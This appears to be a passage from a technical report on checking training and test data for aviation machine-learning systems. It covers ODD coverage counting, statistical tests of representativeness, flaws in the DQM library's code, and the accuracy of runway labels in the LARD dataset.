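| **Total cells** | | **55,296,000** | **192,000** |

The adjustment removed 99.7% of the cells. The other aircraft flew level in all the scenarios, so the team gave its vertical speed a single bin. The team also gave the previous advisory a single bin, because it does not describe the geometry of the encounter.

Two constraints then cut the 192,000 cells to 76,416, a reduction of 60%. One removes encounters in which the aircraft are too far apart in height to come within 100 ft of each other in the time left. At the maximum vertical speed, an aircraft climbs or descends about 53 ft per second, so the largest height difference that matters $\tau$ seconds before closest approach is

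$$h_{\max}(\tau) = \min(1500,\ 100 + 53.3\,\tau)\ \text{ft}$$

With 10 seconds left, the height limit is 633 ft. With more than about 26 seconds left, the whole range of heights matters. The other constraint removes encounters in which the aircraft are moving apart vertically, which make up half of all the cells. The height limit removes about a fifth of the rest.

The database held 1.97 million rows from the team's earlier simulations, but these filled only 6,455 of the 192,000 cells (3.4%), averaging about 300 rows per filled cell. Of the 76,416 cells left after the constraints were applied, they filled 2,001 (2.6%). More than two-thirds of the filled cells were among those the team had removed as irrelevant. Low coverage was to be expected, because nobody had designed the simulations to cover the ODD. The list of 74,415 empty cells is more useful than the coverage figures, because the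 team can turn those cells into new scenarios.

Stefani and colleagues write that the reduction discards no safety-relevant combination, but the constraint on diverging aircraft seems to discard some. For example, two aircraft that are 50 ft apart vertically, 5 seconds from closest approach and separating at 300 ft per minute will gain only 25 ft. They will pass 75 ft apart vertically, which is inside the team's own 100 ft limit. Encounters that would end safely if left alone also need testing, because a wrong advisory could turn the aircraft back towards each other.

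The adjustment made before the constraints matters more, because even full coverage of the remaining cells would provide no evidence about climbing or descending intruders, which the ODD includes. If all 55 million cells were restored, the database could fill at most 3.6% of them.

The team presents the study as a proof of concept. After the adjustment only three parameters vary, and the team did not need to merge any. The method also applies only to parameters that engineers can put on a scale, so categories such as the type of runway marking need separate treatment. The same approach seems unlikely to work for the landing system when weather and lighting are included. Removing 60% of its cells would still leave 1.25 billion, and few combinations of cloud, sun and aircraft position are physically impossible.

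### How many examples a cell needs

DLR counts a cell as covered once it contains a single example. An earlier check by EASA and Collins Aerospace, an aircraft equipment maker, requires a sufficient number of examples in each subspace of the ODD. It comes from ForMuLA, a joint project on using formal methods (mathematical analysis and proof) to check machine learning. EASA's *IPC Project ForMuLA* describes how the project tested its techniques on a deep-learning model that estimates the remaining life of mechanical bearings in airborne equipment, to support maintenance on the ground.

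According to Stefani and colleagues, the ForMuLA report supports the check with planned sampling, including Latin hypercube sampling, which spreads the examples evenly over each parameter's range but does not guarantee that every combination of values occurs. The demonstration covered only the combinations of mission pattern and operating environment. The project team judged the result by looking at the distribution and did not specify how finely to divide the domain. ForMuLA's check requires more data in each subspace than DLR's does, but its pass criterion is less exact.

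*Bidirectional Traceability between Datasets and ODDs* (Rabe, 2026) describes a doctoral project on road vehicles and drones that treats completeness and sufficient support as separate requirements. The project defines the ODD as a set of scenarios and uses logical conditions to rule out implausible ones, such as a car crossing a two-lane motorway. A dataset is complete if it covers the remaining scenarios, and it has sufficient support if it contains a minimum number of data points for each. Engineers add data where there is too little and can delete data that is not needed for the ODD.

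A short calculation shows why the minimum matters. Suppose a model fails on 10% of the images that belong in a cell. A single test image then has a 90% chance of missing the problem. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, engineers need

$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.9} \approx 29$$

independent images in that cell, or 29 million for a million cells. With a fixed budget, finer bins leave less evidence in each one.

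### What MLEAP tested

MLEAP (Machine Learning Application Approval) tried a wider range of methods. Airbus Protect (a risk-management subsidiary of Airbus), LNE and Numalis (a French company that makes software for checking neural networks) carried out the project for EASA from May 2022 to May 2024. The European Union funded the project, which had a budget of €1.475 million according to EASA slides. The consortium wrote the final report, *Machine Learning Application Approval* (EASA, 2024), whose opinions are not necessarily the agency's.

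The project had three use cases:

- Transcribing air traffic control speech, with a target of 10% of words wrong.
- Finding dents and lightning damage in photographs of aircraft, with a target of 95% accuracy.
- Reproducing the lookup tables of ACAS Xu with a neural network.

The consortium surveyed more than 80 references and then tested the methods that looked usable.

| Method | What it examines | Outcome on the use cases |
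|---|---|---|
| Search for uncovered combinations | Recorded attributes that rarely or never occur together | Found gaps in the speech data |
| Principal component analysis (PCA) | Empty areas in a two-dimensional plot of the data | Showed sparse areas in the damage photographs |
| Entropy | Variety of the pixel values and labels | Useful as a rough check |
| Neuron coverage | Parts of the trained network that the data activate | Depended on the activation threshold |
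| Feature-space characterisation | Position of the data in the model's internal representation | Inconclusive |

The search for uncovered combinations is the method closest to counting cells. It looks for the shortest combinations of attributes that have fewer examples than a chosen threshold. If a pair is too rare, the search reports it and skips every longer combination that contains it. In the speech data, the search found too few women with Italian, Portuguese or Chinese accents, but it could not show whether the model did worse on them. The search also requires recorded attributes. Many of the speakers' roles were unknown, and the damage photographs had so little information attached that the consortium did not run the search on them.

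PCA needs no recorded attributes because it works on the pixels. However, engineers can't tell what to photograph next from an empty area in the plot, as they could from an empty cell, because each axis mixes thousands of pixel values.

The lightning photographs also show how such a plot can make a dataset look more complete than it is. There were only 37 of them, 28 for training, 6 for validation and 3 for testing. The consortium added 20 altered copies of each lightning example and plotted the data again. The scattered points now formed a continuous region, which the consortium took as a sign of better completeness. However, its measurements of image entropy suggested that the copies mostly redistributed existing information. The entropy result is more convincing, because an altered copy shows the same damage on the same aircraft.

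The ACAS Xu data show how much depends on the choice of bins. The dataset has exactly one row for each combination of its recorded input values:

$$10 \times 12 \times 12 \times 41 \times 39 \times 41 = 94{,}404{,}960$$

By this measure coverage is 100%, and the consortium saw little point in searching for gaps. But in a separate exercise, it divided the distance between the aircraft into four risk classes, and none of the 94 million rows had a distance between 1,001 and 2,000 ft. (Elsewhere in the same exercise, it recorded all four classes as present.) The consortium blamed its choice of classes, which it had made without expert advice. Still, the network will have to respond to an aircraft 1,500 ft away, and the dataset has no example of the correct response at that distance.

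The consortium mainly recommended never relying on a single method. Engineers should check the data against the ODD before training, then use the trained model's behaviour to find weaknesses that the first check missed. As a reasonable first step, the consortium would ask designers to document whether they ensured completeness in relation to the factors that affect it, such as task difficulty and the number of input dimensions. Designers would also explain which methods they chose and why, so that experts could judge whether the work was sufficient.

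This advice concerns process and includes no threshold that an applicant could aim for. In the executive summary of the *MLEAP Final Report*, Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues concede that all the methods still provide fuzzy information and need rigorous expert analysis. According to EASA (2024), the project's first findings nevertheless contributed to Issue 2 of the concept paper, and the agency expected the final report to support its rulemaking and its work on the industry standard.

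### Finding ODD conditions in existing images

Counting cells requires a record of the conditions in each image, which LARD's real images lack. People can add this information by hand, but that is slow for a large dataset.

*Specifying Operational Design Domain in Autonomous Driving for Comprehensive Data Evaluation* (Barzamini, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) describes a semi-automated method that uses AI models for much of this work. The team, which includes researchers from General Motors, calls it FODSE (Framing ODDs as Domain Specifications for Evaluation). FODSE first uses retrieved documents to help turn a vague ODD attribute, such as "lane markings", into a structured specification that distinguishes its variants. It then uses multimodal models, which process both images and text, to check which of these variants appear in a dataset. On two widely used driving datasets, FODSE reached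 accuracies of up to 96.8% for lane markings and 97.8% for road users.

A similar tool could help with the runway detector, whose ODD includes visual concepts that nobody has counted in LARD. It could estimate how many images show a clearly visible piano, or how many of the real images show clouds.

Even a small error rate matters for rare conditions, though, and those are the ones engineers most need to find. Suppose 100 images in a dataset of 100,000 show a wet runway, and the tool wrongly reports a wet runway in 1% of the others. The wet-runway cell would then contain 999 false cases and at most 100 real ones, so it would look well filled even though over 90% of its images showed something else. A person should therefore check the images in any cell that has few of them, and the small number makes this feasible.

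### How full coverage can mislead

A dataset can fill every cell and still leave dangerous gaps. One cause is bins that are too coarse, and bins of equal width can be too coarse for the model in one part of a range but not in another. For example, the LARD 2.0 distance range, from 280 to 6,000 m, can be divided into ten equal bands of 572 m. In the newer images, a runway 45 m wide shrinks from 143 to 47 pixels across the nearest band, but only from 7.4 to 6.7 pixels across the farthest. One image could count as covering the nearest band, even though the runway's apparent size changes threefold within it. Bands that widen with distance would suit the detector better. If each one ended about 36% farther away than it began, ten bands would still cover the range, and the apparent size would change by the same proportion in each.

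A missing parameter causes a gap that no choice of bins can fix. For example, Bougacha and colleagues' detector was trained only on X-Plane images. If the engineers had listed the image source as a parameter with five values, at least four-fifths of the cells would have been empty.

The model can also fail on conditions that its training data cover, as Dario and colleagues' detector often did inside the landing cone. Stefani and colleagues accept that coverage is necessary but not sufficient, and compare it with a known limit of software testing. Running a faulty line of code reveals the fault only if the line corrupts the program's state and the corruption then reaches the output. Similarly, an image in a cell shows that engineers have tried those conditions, but not that the model handles them correctly. The cells also don't necessarily match the way the model represents its inputs. A network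 can represent two images from the same cell very differently and two from distant cells in nearly the same way.

Engineers should report the model's errors for each region of the domain alongside the coverage. If errors cluster in a region with plenty of data, engineers can divide that region more finely or look for a missing parameter.

Engineers can also raise the coverage figure without new data by widening the bins or excluding empty cells. With a single bin per parameter, one image gives 100% coverage. Engineers should therefore choose the bins and exclusions before counting the images, and an assessor needs to see the bins and the reason for each exclusion.

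## Checking that the dataset matches expected conditions

A dataset can cover the whole ODD and still have the wrong proportions. If one landing in ten takes place in poor visibility but only one test image in twenty shows it, the average error on the test set will be lower than the error in service. To check the proportions, engineers need a reference distribution and a way to measure how much the dataset differs from it.

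### Where the expected distribution comes from

Engineers can write down the target distribution before they collect any data. An auditor will like this because nobody can adjust the target to suit the dataset, but the target can still differ from real operating conditions. For example, the shares of 26%, 35% and 39% suggested earlier for the three segments of the approach assume a constant speed, but an aircraft that slows down on approach spends more of its time near the runway.

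Traffic records such as ADS-B show where aircraft fly, but not what a camera would have seen, and ground receivers can lose an aircraft near the end of a landing, when it is low. Busy runways also dominate these records because they have more landings. Bougacha and colleagues planned the same number of images for every runway in LARD 2.0, which gives a quiet runway as much weight as a busy one. Weather archives have a different bias because they count hours rather than landings, so they include hours when fog diverted flights and nobody landed.

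Field data from aircraft cameras includes everything the camera sees, but there is usually little of it, and people choose what to record. Crews tend to schedule test flights for convenient weather, and enthusiasts post videos of the landings they find interesting.

*Uncertainty-Aware Measurement of Scenario Suite Representativeness for Autonomous Systems* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and colleagues, 2025) adds two precautions for road vehicles. The first is to compare the data only with real conditions inside the ODD. If 200 of 1,000 recorded landings took place at night and the ODD covers only daylight, engineers should calculate the expected share of each condition from the other 800.

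The second precaution is to treat the reference as an estimate. The method starts with a prior guess $y_k$ for the share of each category $k$, gives it the weight of $n_0$ imaginary observations, and updates it with $c_k$ real observations out of $n$:

$$\hat{p}_k = \frac{n_0\,y_k + c_k}{n_0 + n}$$

Suppose experts expect poor visibility in 10% of landings, and 6 of 40 recorded landings had it. The combined estimate is 14.4% if the experts' guess is given the weight of 5 observations, and 13.3% if it is given the weight of 20. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues calculate the mismatch at both ends of such a range of weights and report an interval. The interval shows how much the result depends on confidence in the experts, but it leaves out the chance variation in the records, which is much larger here. Six landings out of 40 are compatible with a true share from about 6% to 30%.

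Their numerical example seems circular. They built a suite of 1,600 driving scenarios that deliberately overweights difficult conditions (adverse weather by a factor of 1.4, for instance), yet they report a mismatch below 0.5%. The published distances fit the formula exactly if the suite's own 1,600 counts were used as the real observations. In that case, the reference was nearly a copy of the suite, and the same figures imply a distance of about 0.37 from the experts' guess, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap).

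### A test that depends on the number of images

The usual test for categories is the chi-square test. It compares the observed count $O_k$ in each category with the expected count $E_k$:

$$\chi^2 = \sum_k \frac{(O_k - E_k)^2}{E_k}$$

Suppose the specification calls for 70% of images in good visibility, 20% in moderate and 10% in poor, and the dataset has 75%, 20% and 5%. With 100 images,

$$\chi^2 = \frac{(75-70)^2}{70} + \frac{(20-20)^2}{20} + \frac{(5-10)^2}{10} \approx 2.9$$

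For three categories, the statistic for a random sample from the specified distribution exceeds 5.99 only 5% of the time, so the dataset passes at the 5% level. With 10,000 images in the same proportions, the statistic is about 286 and the dataset fails. It starts to fail at about 210 images. A small dataset can pass because it has too few images to reveal the mismatch, and a very large one can fail over a difference that doesn't matter. The documentation of SDV, a library for synthetic data, warns that people can manipulate the test by changing the amount of data, and recommends measuring the difference instead.

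The test is still useful for finding faults in a random collection process. But a data-quality requirement is about the dataset that the engineers have, whose proportions they can simply count. What they need is a limit on the size of the difference. One suitable measure is the total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute differences between the observed shares $q_k$ and the specified shares $p_k$:

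$$D = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_k |q_k - p_k|$$

In the visibility example, $D$ is 0.05 whether the dataset has 100 images or 10,000. Engineers can derive the limit on $D$ from how accurately they need to estimate the average error. If the model's error rates in the best and worst categories differ by $\Delta$, the wrong proportions can shift the average error by at most $D \times \Delta$. Suppose the detector fails on 1% of images in good visibility, 5% in moderate and 30% in poor. The average error is 4.7% with the specified proportions and 3.25% with the dataset's, so the test set underestimates the error rate by almost a third. To keep the shift within half a percentage point, $D$ must be no more than $0.005/0.29 \approx 0.017$.

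A single distance isn't enough, though, because moving five percentage points from good to moderate visibility gives the same $D$ as halving the share of poor visibility but does much less harm. A sensible requirement would also set a minimum for each category, such as 90% of its specified share. Small random samples will often fail to meet a limit this tight, because chance alone produces an average $D$ of about 0.046 with 100 images. Engineers who generate their images can avoid this by filling a quota for each category.

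### The measures in DQM

Confiance.ai produced DQM (Data Quality Metrics), an open Python library for such checks. IRT SystemX developed it with Atos and CEA, and a second version was in preparation in 2026. Chaouche, Randon and colleagues report in *DQM* (2024) that Confiance.ai used the library to evaluate industrial datasets, including some for autonomous driving. IRT SystemX reports in its own *DQM* (2025) that Naval Group and Valeo have integrated the library into their methods and that experiments showed it to be effective, but gives no figures.

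IRT SystemX's *Welcome to dqm-ml ‘s documentation* defines representativeness as agreement between the data's distribution and a specification, much like the draft ED-324. But in DQM, "completeness" means the share of fields that contain a value, and "diversity" covers the presence of everything the ODD requires, which is closer to what aviation means by completeness.

| Measure in DQM | What it calculates | Main limitation |
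|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Share of filled fields | Ignores what the values are |
| Chi-square | Difference between observed and expected counts | Depends on sample size |
| Kolmogorov-Smirnov | Largest gap between cumulative distributions | Depends on sample size |
| GRTE | Difference in entropy | Ignores which category has which share |
| Simpson and Gini-Simpson | Chance that two random items differ | Has no specification to compare with |

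In the sample output of IRT SystemX's *Guideline*, four columns have completeness scores of 1, 0.782, 0.48 and 0.211. A weather column with "clear" in every row would score 1, even though it covers only one weather condition. Completeness still matters for representativeness because the library drops missing values before it tests a distribution. If people record visibility mainly when it is poor, the remaining values will overrepresent poor visibility.

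The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test suits continuous parameters such as roll. It compares the share of data $F_n(x)$ at or below each value $x$ with the share $F(x)$ that the specification predicts, and takes the largest gap:

$$D_n = \max_x |F_n(x) - F(x)|$$

Suppose the specification calls for roll angles spread evenly between −10° and 10°, but the generator uses Gaussian noise that puts 93% of the values in that range, roughly as in the first version of LARD. The largest gap between the two cumulative distributions is about 0.066. At the 5% level, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov limit is about $1.36/\sqrt{n}$, which is 0.136 for 100 images and 0.029 for the 2,221 images in LARD's synthetic test set. The smaller dataset would usually pass and the larger one would fail.

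Confiance.ai devised GRTE (granular relative and theoretical entropy) itself. Entropy, $H = -\sum_k p_k \ln p_k$, measures how evenly the data are spread over the categories. Adjed and Djato, in *Source code for dqm.representativeness.metric*, calculate the score as

$$\text{GRTE} = e^{-2\,|H_{\text{expected}} - H_{\text{observed}}|}$$

A score of 1 means that the two entropies are equal. The visibility example scores about 0.80 at any sample size, which avoids the main weakness of the chi-square test. But entropy doesn't depend on which category has which proportion. A dataset with 10% good, 20% moderate and 70% poor visibility has the same entropy as the specification, so it scores 1.

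The default pass mark makes this worse, because the second version's code in DQM-ML (2026) labels any score above 0.5 "high representativeness". Under the formula, a dataset with 80% good visibility, 20% moderate and no poor visibility scores 0.55, so it would get that label. The measures can also give sharply conflicting results. In the guide's sample output, three columns have GRTE scores of 0.84, 0.76 and 0.70, all above the pass mark, but the chi-square test gives each of them a probability below $10^{-33}$ of arising by chance from the reference distribution.

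The two diversity indices don't use a specification. Adjed and Djato (2025), in *Coverage for dqm/diversity/metric.py*, define them for $N$ items with $n_k$ in category $k$:

$$\text{Simpson} = 1 - \frac{\sum_k n_k(n_k-1)}{N(N-1)}, \qquad \text{Gini-Simpson} = 1 - \sum_k \left(\frac{n_k}{N}\right)^2$$

The Simpson and Gini-Simpson indices both give the chance that two randomly chosen items belong to different categories. For the Simpson index, the same item can't be picked twice, which makes almost no difference in a large dataset. The specified visibility shares have a Gini-Simpson index of 0.46. A dataset split equally between good and moderate visibility scores 0.50, so it looks more diverse even though it is missing a whole category. The documentation also lists a relative diversity measure, but in the September 2025 code the function for it only prints its input.

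Some details of the code would matter to anyone who used it as certification evidence:

- Both versions offer only normal and uniform reference distributions. The first rejects categorical data, so it can't run the visibility example.
- If the user gives no parameters, the code takes them from the data. A dataset with roll angles spread evenly from 0° to 3° would then match a uniform distribution, whatever range the ODD specifies.
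- The first version treats the upper limit of a uniform range as its width. Given limits of −10° and 10°, its chi-square and GRTE functions compare the data with values between −10° and 0°.
- The second version runs the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test on a random subset, with at most 500 values from each batch of data. Two runs on one dataset can disagree unless the user fixes the random seed.

The most serious problem is that the chi-square test simulates the expected counts instead of calculating them. Adjed and Djato's *Source code for dqm.representativeness.utils* draws as many random values from the reference distribution as there are data points, and counts how many fall in each bin. The second version does the same. Chance variation then affects both sides of the comparison, which roughly doubles the statistic for datasets that follow the specification. With ten bins, about half of all such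 datasets would fail a test that should reject only 5% of them. The correct expected count is the number of images multiplied by the bin's specified probability.

DQM also has "domain gap" measures, which compare two sets of images using features extracted by a trained network. These measures don't need a record of the conditions, so engineers could use them to compare LARD's synthetic and real images. A large gap would show that the sets differ, but not whether the cause was the weather, the camera or the rendering.

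### Combinations that separate checks miss

The definition in the draft ED-324 applies to the distribution of each parameter separately, so a dataset can satisfy it and still lack a dangerous combination of conditions. Suppose a landing system has to work at night and in rain, each of which occurs in 20% of landings. If rain is equally likely by day and by night, 4% of landings have both, but a dataset could match both 20% figures without including any rainy night landings.

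| Condition | Specified | In the dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Day, dry | 64% | 60% |
| Day, rain | 16% | 20% |
| Night, dry | 16% | 20% |
| Night, rain | 4% | 0% |

Exactly 20% of the images in the dataset show night and 20% show rain, so the dataset matches the expected conditions perfectly when each parameter is checked separately. But it has no images of rainy nights, when reflections on a wet runway could confuse the detector. Checking the four combinations of day or night and rain or no rain gives a total variation distance of 0.08. The dataset would pass a chi-square test on these combinations with 100 images (a statistic of 6.25 against a limit of 7.81) but fail with 1,000.

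Engineers can't specify a share for every combination of many parameters, for the same reason they can't fill every cell. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues reduce the work by stating which parameters depend on each other. Their driving example has five parameters with two values each, so there are 32 combinations and a full specification needs 31 independent numbers. They let weather and speed depend on the type of road, and traffic depend on the time of day, which leaves eight numbers to specify. But any dependency they leave out is also missing from the reference. Their model treats adverse weather as equally likely by day and by night, so it would underestimate how often fog occurs at night if fog mostly forms overnight.

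Testing many parameters separately also produces false alarms. If a dataset matches on six independent parameters, the chance that it fails at least one of six tests at the 5% level is $1 - 0.95^6$, or about 26%. Engineers should decide in advance how to treat a single failure, or they will be tempted to resample until every test passes.

### LARD's distribution checks

Cappi and colleagues checked LARD's representativeness by comparing plots of image properties, without a test statistic or a tolerance.

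| Property | What the plots show |
|---|---|
| Runway position | Centred in the training and test sets, with few runways near the top or bottom; shifted down and to the right in the real images |
| Box shape | Height mostly 0.5 to 1.5 times the width in the training, test and real images |
| Share of the box that the runway fills | Mostly 20% to 80% in both the training and test sets |
| Box area | Roughly the same distribution in the training and test sets, with few large boxes |
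| Distance | Many images close to the runway, and the rest spread fairly evenly, in both the synthetic and real test images |

The empty bands at the top and bottom come from the limits on pitch and from the strips that users crop to remove the watermark. Cappi and colleagues worry more about the shortage of large boxes, which might bias the detector when the aircraft is close to the runway. The shortage is partly due to geometry. A runway fills much of the picture only in the last few hundred metres, so a dataset that matched the time spent at each distance would also have few large boxes.

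The comparison of distances is only approximate. The real images come with the time left before landing but not the distance, so Cappi and colleagues used time as a substitute, reasoning that aircraft land at comparable speeds. But one minute before landing, an aircraft flying at 120 knots is 3.7 km away and one flying at 160 knots is 4.9 km away. The team also rescaled the distances to fit the plot, so readers can compare only the shapes of the two distributions and cannot tell, for example, whether the real images start farther out.

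A bigger weakness is that Cappi and colleagues compare the training set with the test set, which they assume faithfully represents the image-level ODD. The synthetic parts of both sets came from the same generator, so they should look alike whether or not they match the ODD. Over a third of the training images were outside the landing cone, and the comparison would have missed this if the test set had the same fault. It also could not have revealed the unrealistic landings that Bougacha and colleagues later corrected.

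The 103 real images are the only independent reference in the study, and nobody chose their source to be representative.

Comparing training and test data is still a good way to check the split. LARD's synthetic test images come from different airports than its training images, and if those airports had much wider runways, the box shapes would probably differ. To check representativeness, the team would have to compare each set with a written distribution. LARD 2.0 makes this easier because Bougacha and colleagues drew the values uniformly within the limits for each segment. An engineer can compare the recorded positions with those limits to see whether later rejecting bad images changed the distribution.

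### Realistic frequencies and rare cases

A dataset that matches real frequencies contains few rare cases. Suppose a low sun shines straight at the camera over a wet runway in one landing out of 1,000. A representative test set of 2,000 images would have about two images of this, too few to measure how often the detector fails in that condition. If engineers include 300 such images in the 2,000, they can measure the failure rate, but the condition then makes up 15% of the set instead of 0.1%.

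The documentation of another data-checking library, DataEval's *Dataset Bias and Coverage*, treats wrong proportions and missing conditions as separate problems with separate solutions. Adding rare images improves coverage at the cost of realistic proportions. Engineers can correct for this by weighting the error rates, as for the segments of the approach. Suppose the detector makes these errors:

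| Condition | Images | Errors | Error rate | Share of landings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low sun over a wet runway | 300 | 60 | 20% | 0.1% |
| Everything else | 1,700 | 34 | 2% | 99.9% |

The plain average over the 2,000 images is 4.7%, more than twice the rate that the system would have in service. The weighted average is

$$0.001 \times 20\% + 0.999 \times 2\% \approx 2.02\%$$

Oversampling reduces precision only slightly here. The standard error for ordinary conditions rises from about 0.31 to 0.34 percentage points, because 1,700 images remain instead of nearly 2,000.

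The weighted average is the right estimate for an overall error rate, but glare barely affects it. Even if the detector failed on every glare image, the average would rise only to about 2.1%. A dangerous condition therefore needs its own error limit. Weighting also requires knowing the real frequencies, which are hardest to estimate for rare events, and it can't help if the dataset has no images of the condition.

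Alternatively, engineers can keep two test sets, one that follows the expected frequencies and one for rare or difficult cases. Ducoffe and colleagues similarly split LARD's real test images into nominal conditions and edge cases. Each set can then have its own specified distribution and pass mark. Engineers have to fix the rule for assigning images before anyone runs the detector. Otherwise they could improve the nominal score by moving every image the detector gets wrong into the difficult set.

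Training data don't have to match real frequencies as closely, because nobody uses them to estimate the error rate in service. Engineers can include extra glare images so that the model has enough examples to learn from. They normally wouldn't then weight the training loss by real frequencies, because that would again give those 300 images only 0.1% of the influence. But because glare is overrepresented in the training data, the model's confidence scores may no longer match how often it is right in ordinary conditions.

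Whether an oversampled dataset counts as representative depends on the definition. The draft ED-324 requires agreement with the specified distribution, so a dataset with 15% glare meets the requirement if engineers specified that share. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues report that ISO/PAS 8800, a 2024 document on AI safety in road vehicles, instead requires the data to correspond to the real environment. An applicant who oversamples should therefore state the distribution for each set, the real frequencies, and the reason for the difference.

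The extra images should also come from many runways, because three hundred images of glare from a single approach would meet a 15% quota but show little about glare elsewhere.

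## Checking the accuracy of the labels

Every test of a detector compares its outputs with the labels. If a label marks the runway in the wrong place, the test can count a correct detection as an error or an incorrect one as correct. The accuracy requirement for the runway detector does not set a tolerance for labeling errors.

### What the label records

A detector's label is usually a box, the smallest upright rectangle that contains the object. LARD instead stores the pixel coordinates of the runway's four corners, and software computes the box from them. Engineers cannot recover the corners from a box, so the choice of format limits what they can later do with the data.

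Cappi and colleagues also considered labelling contours, ground markings and the horizon line. Tracing a contour by hand takes longer than marking the runway's four corners, and the horizon shows how the camera is tilted but not where the runway is. A person can mark corners in any picture without knowing anything about the camera, which is essential for frames taken from online videos. The corners can also be used to train detectors that draw boxes and segmentation models that classify each pixel.

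One weakness is that a corner can be hidden, for instance by part of the cockpit in a real picture. Since the ODD requires the whole runway to be visible, labellers should reject such a picture instead of guessing where the corner is.

The other weakness is that a small error in the corners can cause a large error in the aircraft's estimated position. Ducoffe and colleagues report that Daedalean partly dealt with this by adding expert knowledge such as the runway's width, and they left the rest out of scope. Even then, a system that judged distance from the width alone would be off by roughly 700 to 900 m if it made a one-pixel error at 3 NM, where a 45 m runway covers about 7 pixels in the newer images.

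Engineers also need a rule for which runways to label. Bougacha and colleagues measured the average precision of their detector for runways inside and slightly outside the ODD. Average precision runs from 0 to 1 and falls when the detector misses runways or reports false ones. The same detections scored 0.870 when only runways inside the ODD counted as correct answers and 0.967 when runways slightly outside it also counted.

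The team addresses this with a score that counts whichever of the extra runways give the detector its best result. That is reasonable for comparing detectors, but a safety argument requires a scoring rule that engineers set before the test.

### How a small shift changes the score

Engineers usually compare a detected box $A$ with a labelled box $B$ by their intersection over union (IoU), the area they share divided by the total area they cover:

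$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

Suppose the detector is exactly right, but the label is 2 pixels too far right and 2 pixels too low. For a box of 20 × 20 pixels,

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{18^2}{2 \times 20^2 - 18^2} = \frac{324}{476} \approx 0.68$$

The same shift gives an IoU of about 0.96 for a box of 200 × 200 pixels. If the test requires an IoU of 0.75, the perfect detector fails on the small box and passes on the large one. In the newer images, a runway at 3 NM fills a box of 7 × 18 pixels, and the shift gives an IoU of 0.47, which is below even the lenient threshold of 0.5.

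Bougacha and colleagues' detector for runways inside the ODD had an average precision of 0.967 at a threshold of 0.5 and 0.812 at 0.75. Most of that drop may well come from imprecise detections, but some could come from imprecise labels, and the two causes can't be distinguished from the scores alone.

IoU also doesn't measure what the landing system needs. Cappi and colleagues want the detected box to contain the complete runway with a margin of $x$ pixels on each side, because the next stage looks for the corners inside the box. They don't specify $x$. A 200-pixel box that is 2 pixels out of place scores 0.96 but cuts off a strip of the runway, so the label tolerance should be well below the margin the engineers choose.

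### Labels computed by projection

In a glossary based mostly on LNE's certification standards, Avrin (2023) distinguishes manual annotation by a person from automatic annotation by a program. LARD's synthetic images are labelled automatically by software that projects the recorded coordinates of each runway's corners onto the image.

This projection produces a wrong label if the coordinates are wrong, even when the arithmetic is exact, so Cappi and colleagues' claim that it "directly satisfies the requirement for label accuracy" is too strong. The claim was easier to defend for the first version of LARD, where someone had recorded the corners by hand for a small number of runways.

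The problem became clear when several of the same researchers expanded the dataset. They started from an open database of runway corners around the world and found that its positions were usually wrong by a few metres, and by more where an airport had repainted its markings or the satellite picture was misaligned. By their account, an error of a few metres at one corner makes a label unusable. They corrected the coordinates separately for each image source:

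1. They placed a virtual camera at a fixed height above each runway threshold, looking straight down.
2. They reviewed the pictures by hand and discarded runways that were not visible or lacked the right markings.
3. They labelled the piano by hand in 500 pictures and trained a detector to find it in the rest. The bottom corners of the detected box served as the runway's corners.
4. They converted those corners back into latitude and longitude.

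The automatic labels therefore still depend on 500 manual ones, and on the camera's height above the ground. A 5% error in that height causes a 5% error in the calculated runway width, or about 2 m for a 45 m runway. The labels also depend on how a corner is defined, because international standards allow the piano's stripes to stop up to 3 m short of each edge of the runway. A box drawn tightly around the stripes could make a 45 m runway look 39 m wide. Bougacha and colleagues describe the corrected coordinates as highly accurate but do not quantify the remaining error.

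Mistakes in the camera model affect every image instead of one runway. For example, if someone crops the watermark from the original images but forgets to subtract 300 pixels from the labels' vertical coordinates, every label will be off by 300 pixels. An error that large is easy to spot, but a 1% error in the focal length is much harder to notice because it moves a point 1,000 pixels from the centre by only 10 pixels and doesn't move the centre.

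Errors in metres and errors in pixels affect different parts of the approach. The table shows both kinds of error for a 45 m runway in the newer images, assuming the label moves only sideways.

| | From 6,000 m | From 280 m |
|---|---|---|
| Width of the runway | 6.7 pixels | 143 pixels |
| IoU after a 3 m error in the coordinates | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| IoU after a 2-pixel error in marking the picture | 0.54 | 0.97 |

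A coordinate error appears smaller with distance, as the runway does, so it reduces the overlap between the label and the runway equally at every distance. A person's marking error reduces that overlap most when the runway is far away.

### Labels drawn by hand

LARD's 103 real images have manual labels because the videos lack the camera data that projection needs. Labellers marking the corners of a distant runway have to decide where a blurred edge ends, and their attention fades over a long session. They may also follow different rules. On a runway with a displaced threshold, where aircraft must land beyond the start of the paved surface, one labeller could put the near corners at the threshold and another at the start of the paving, perhaps hundreds of metres apart.

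Carmakers have similar problems. *Data Annotation Quality Problems in AI-Enabled Perception System Development* (2025), a case study across several organisations, classifies annotation errors by type, cause and effect, and argues that they spread from the data to the model and then to the system's decisions. *The inconvenient truth of ground truth errors in automotive datasets* examines the labels in widely used driving datasets and proposes three sets of criteria for better ones, one of which removes dubious cases.

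An applicant with its own test aircraft could record the camera's position and orientation and project the labels onto real images too, but this requires very accurate instruments. At the original images' focal length, an error of 0.1° in the camera's recorded direction shifts the label by 6 pixels. The runway is 28 pixels wide at 3 NM, so a sideways shift of 6 pixels reduces the IoU to about 0.65. A person would still need to check the projected corners against the image.

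### What French programmes have published

The public French work on annotation consists mostly of tools and audit criteria and includes hardly any measured error rates. IRT SystemX's *Designing trustworthy AI-based systems* (2025) describes a Confiance.ai guide to annotation quality control and two open-source tools: Pixano, from CEA-List, for annotating images and video, and DebiAI, for looking for biases in the data. The article includes comments from Renault on how useful the tools are, but no figures for label accuracy before or after using them.

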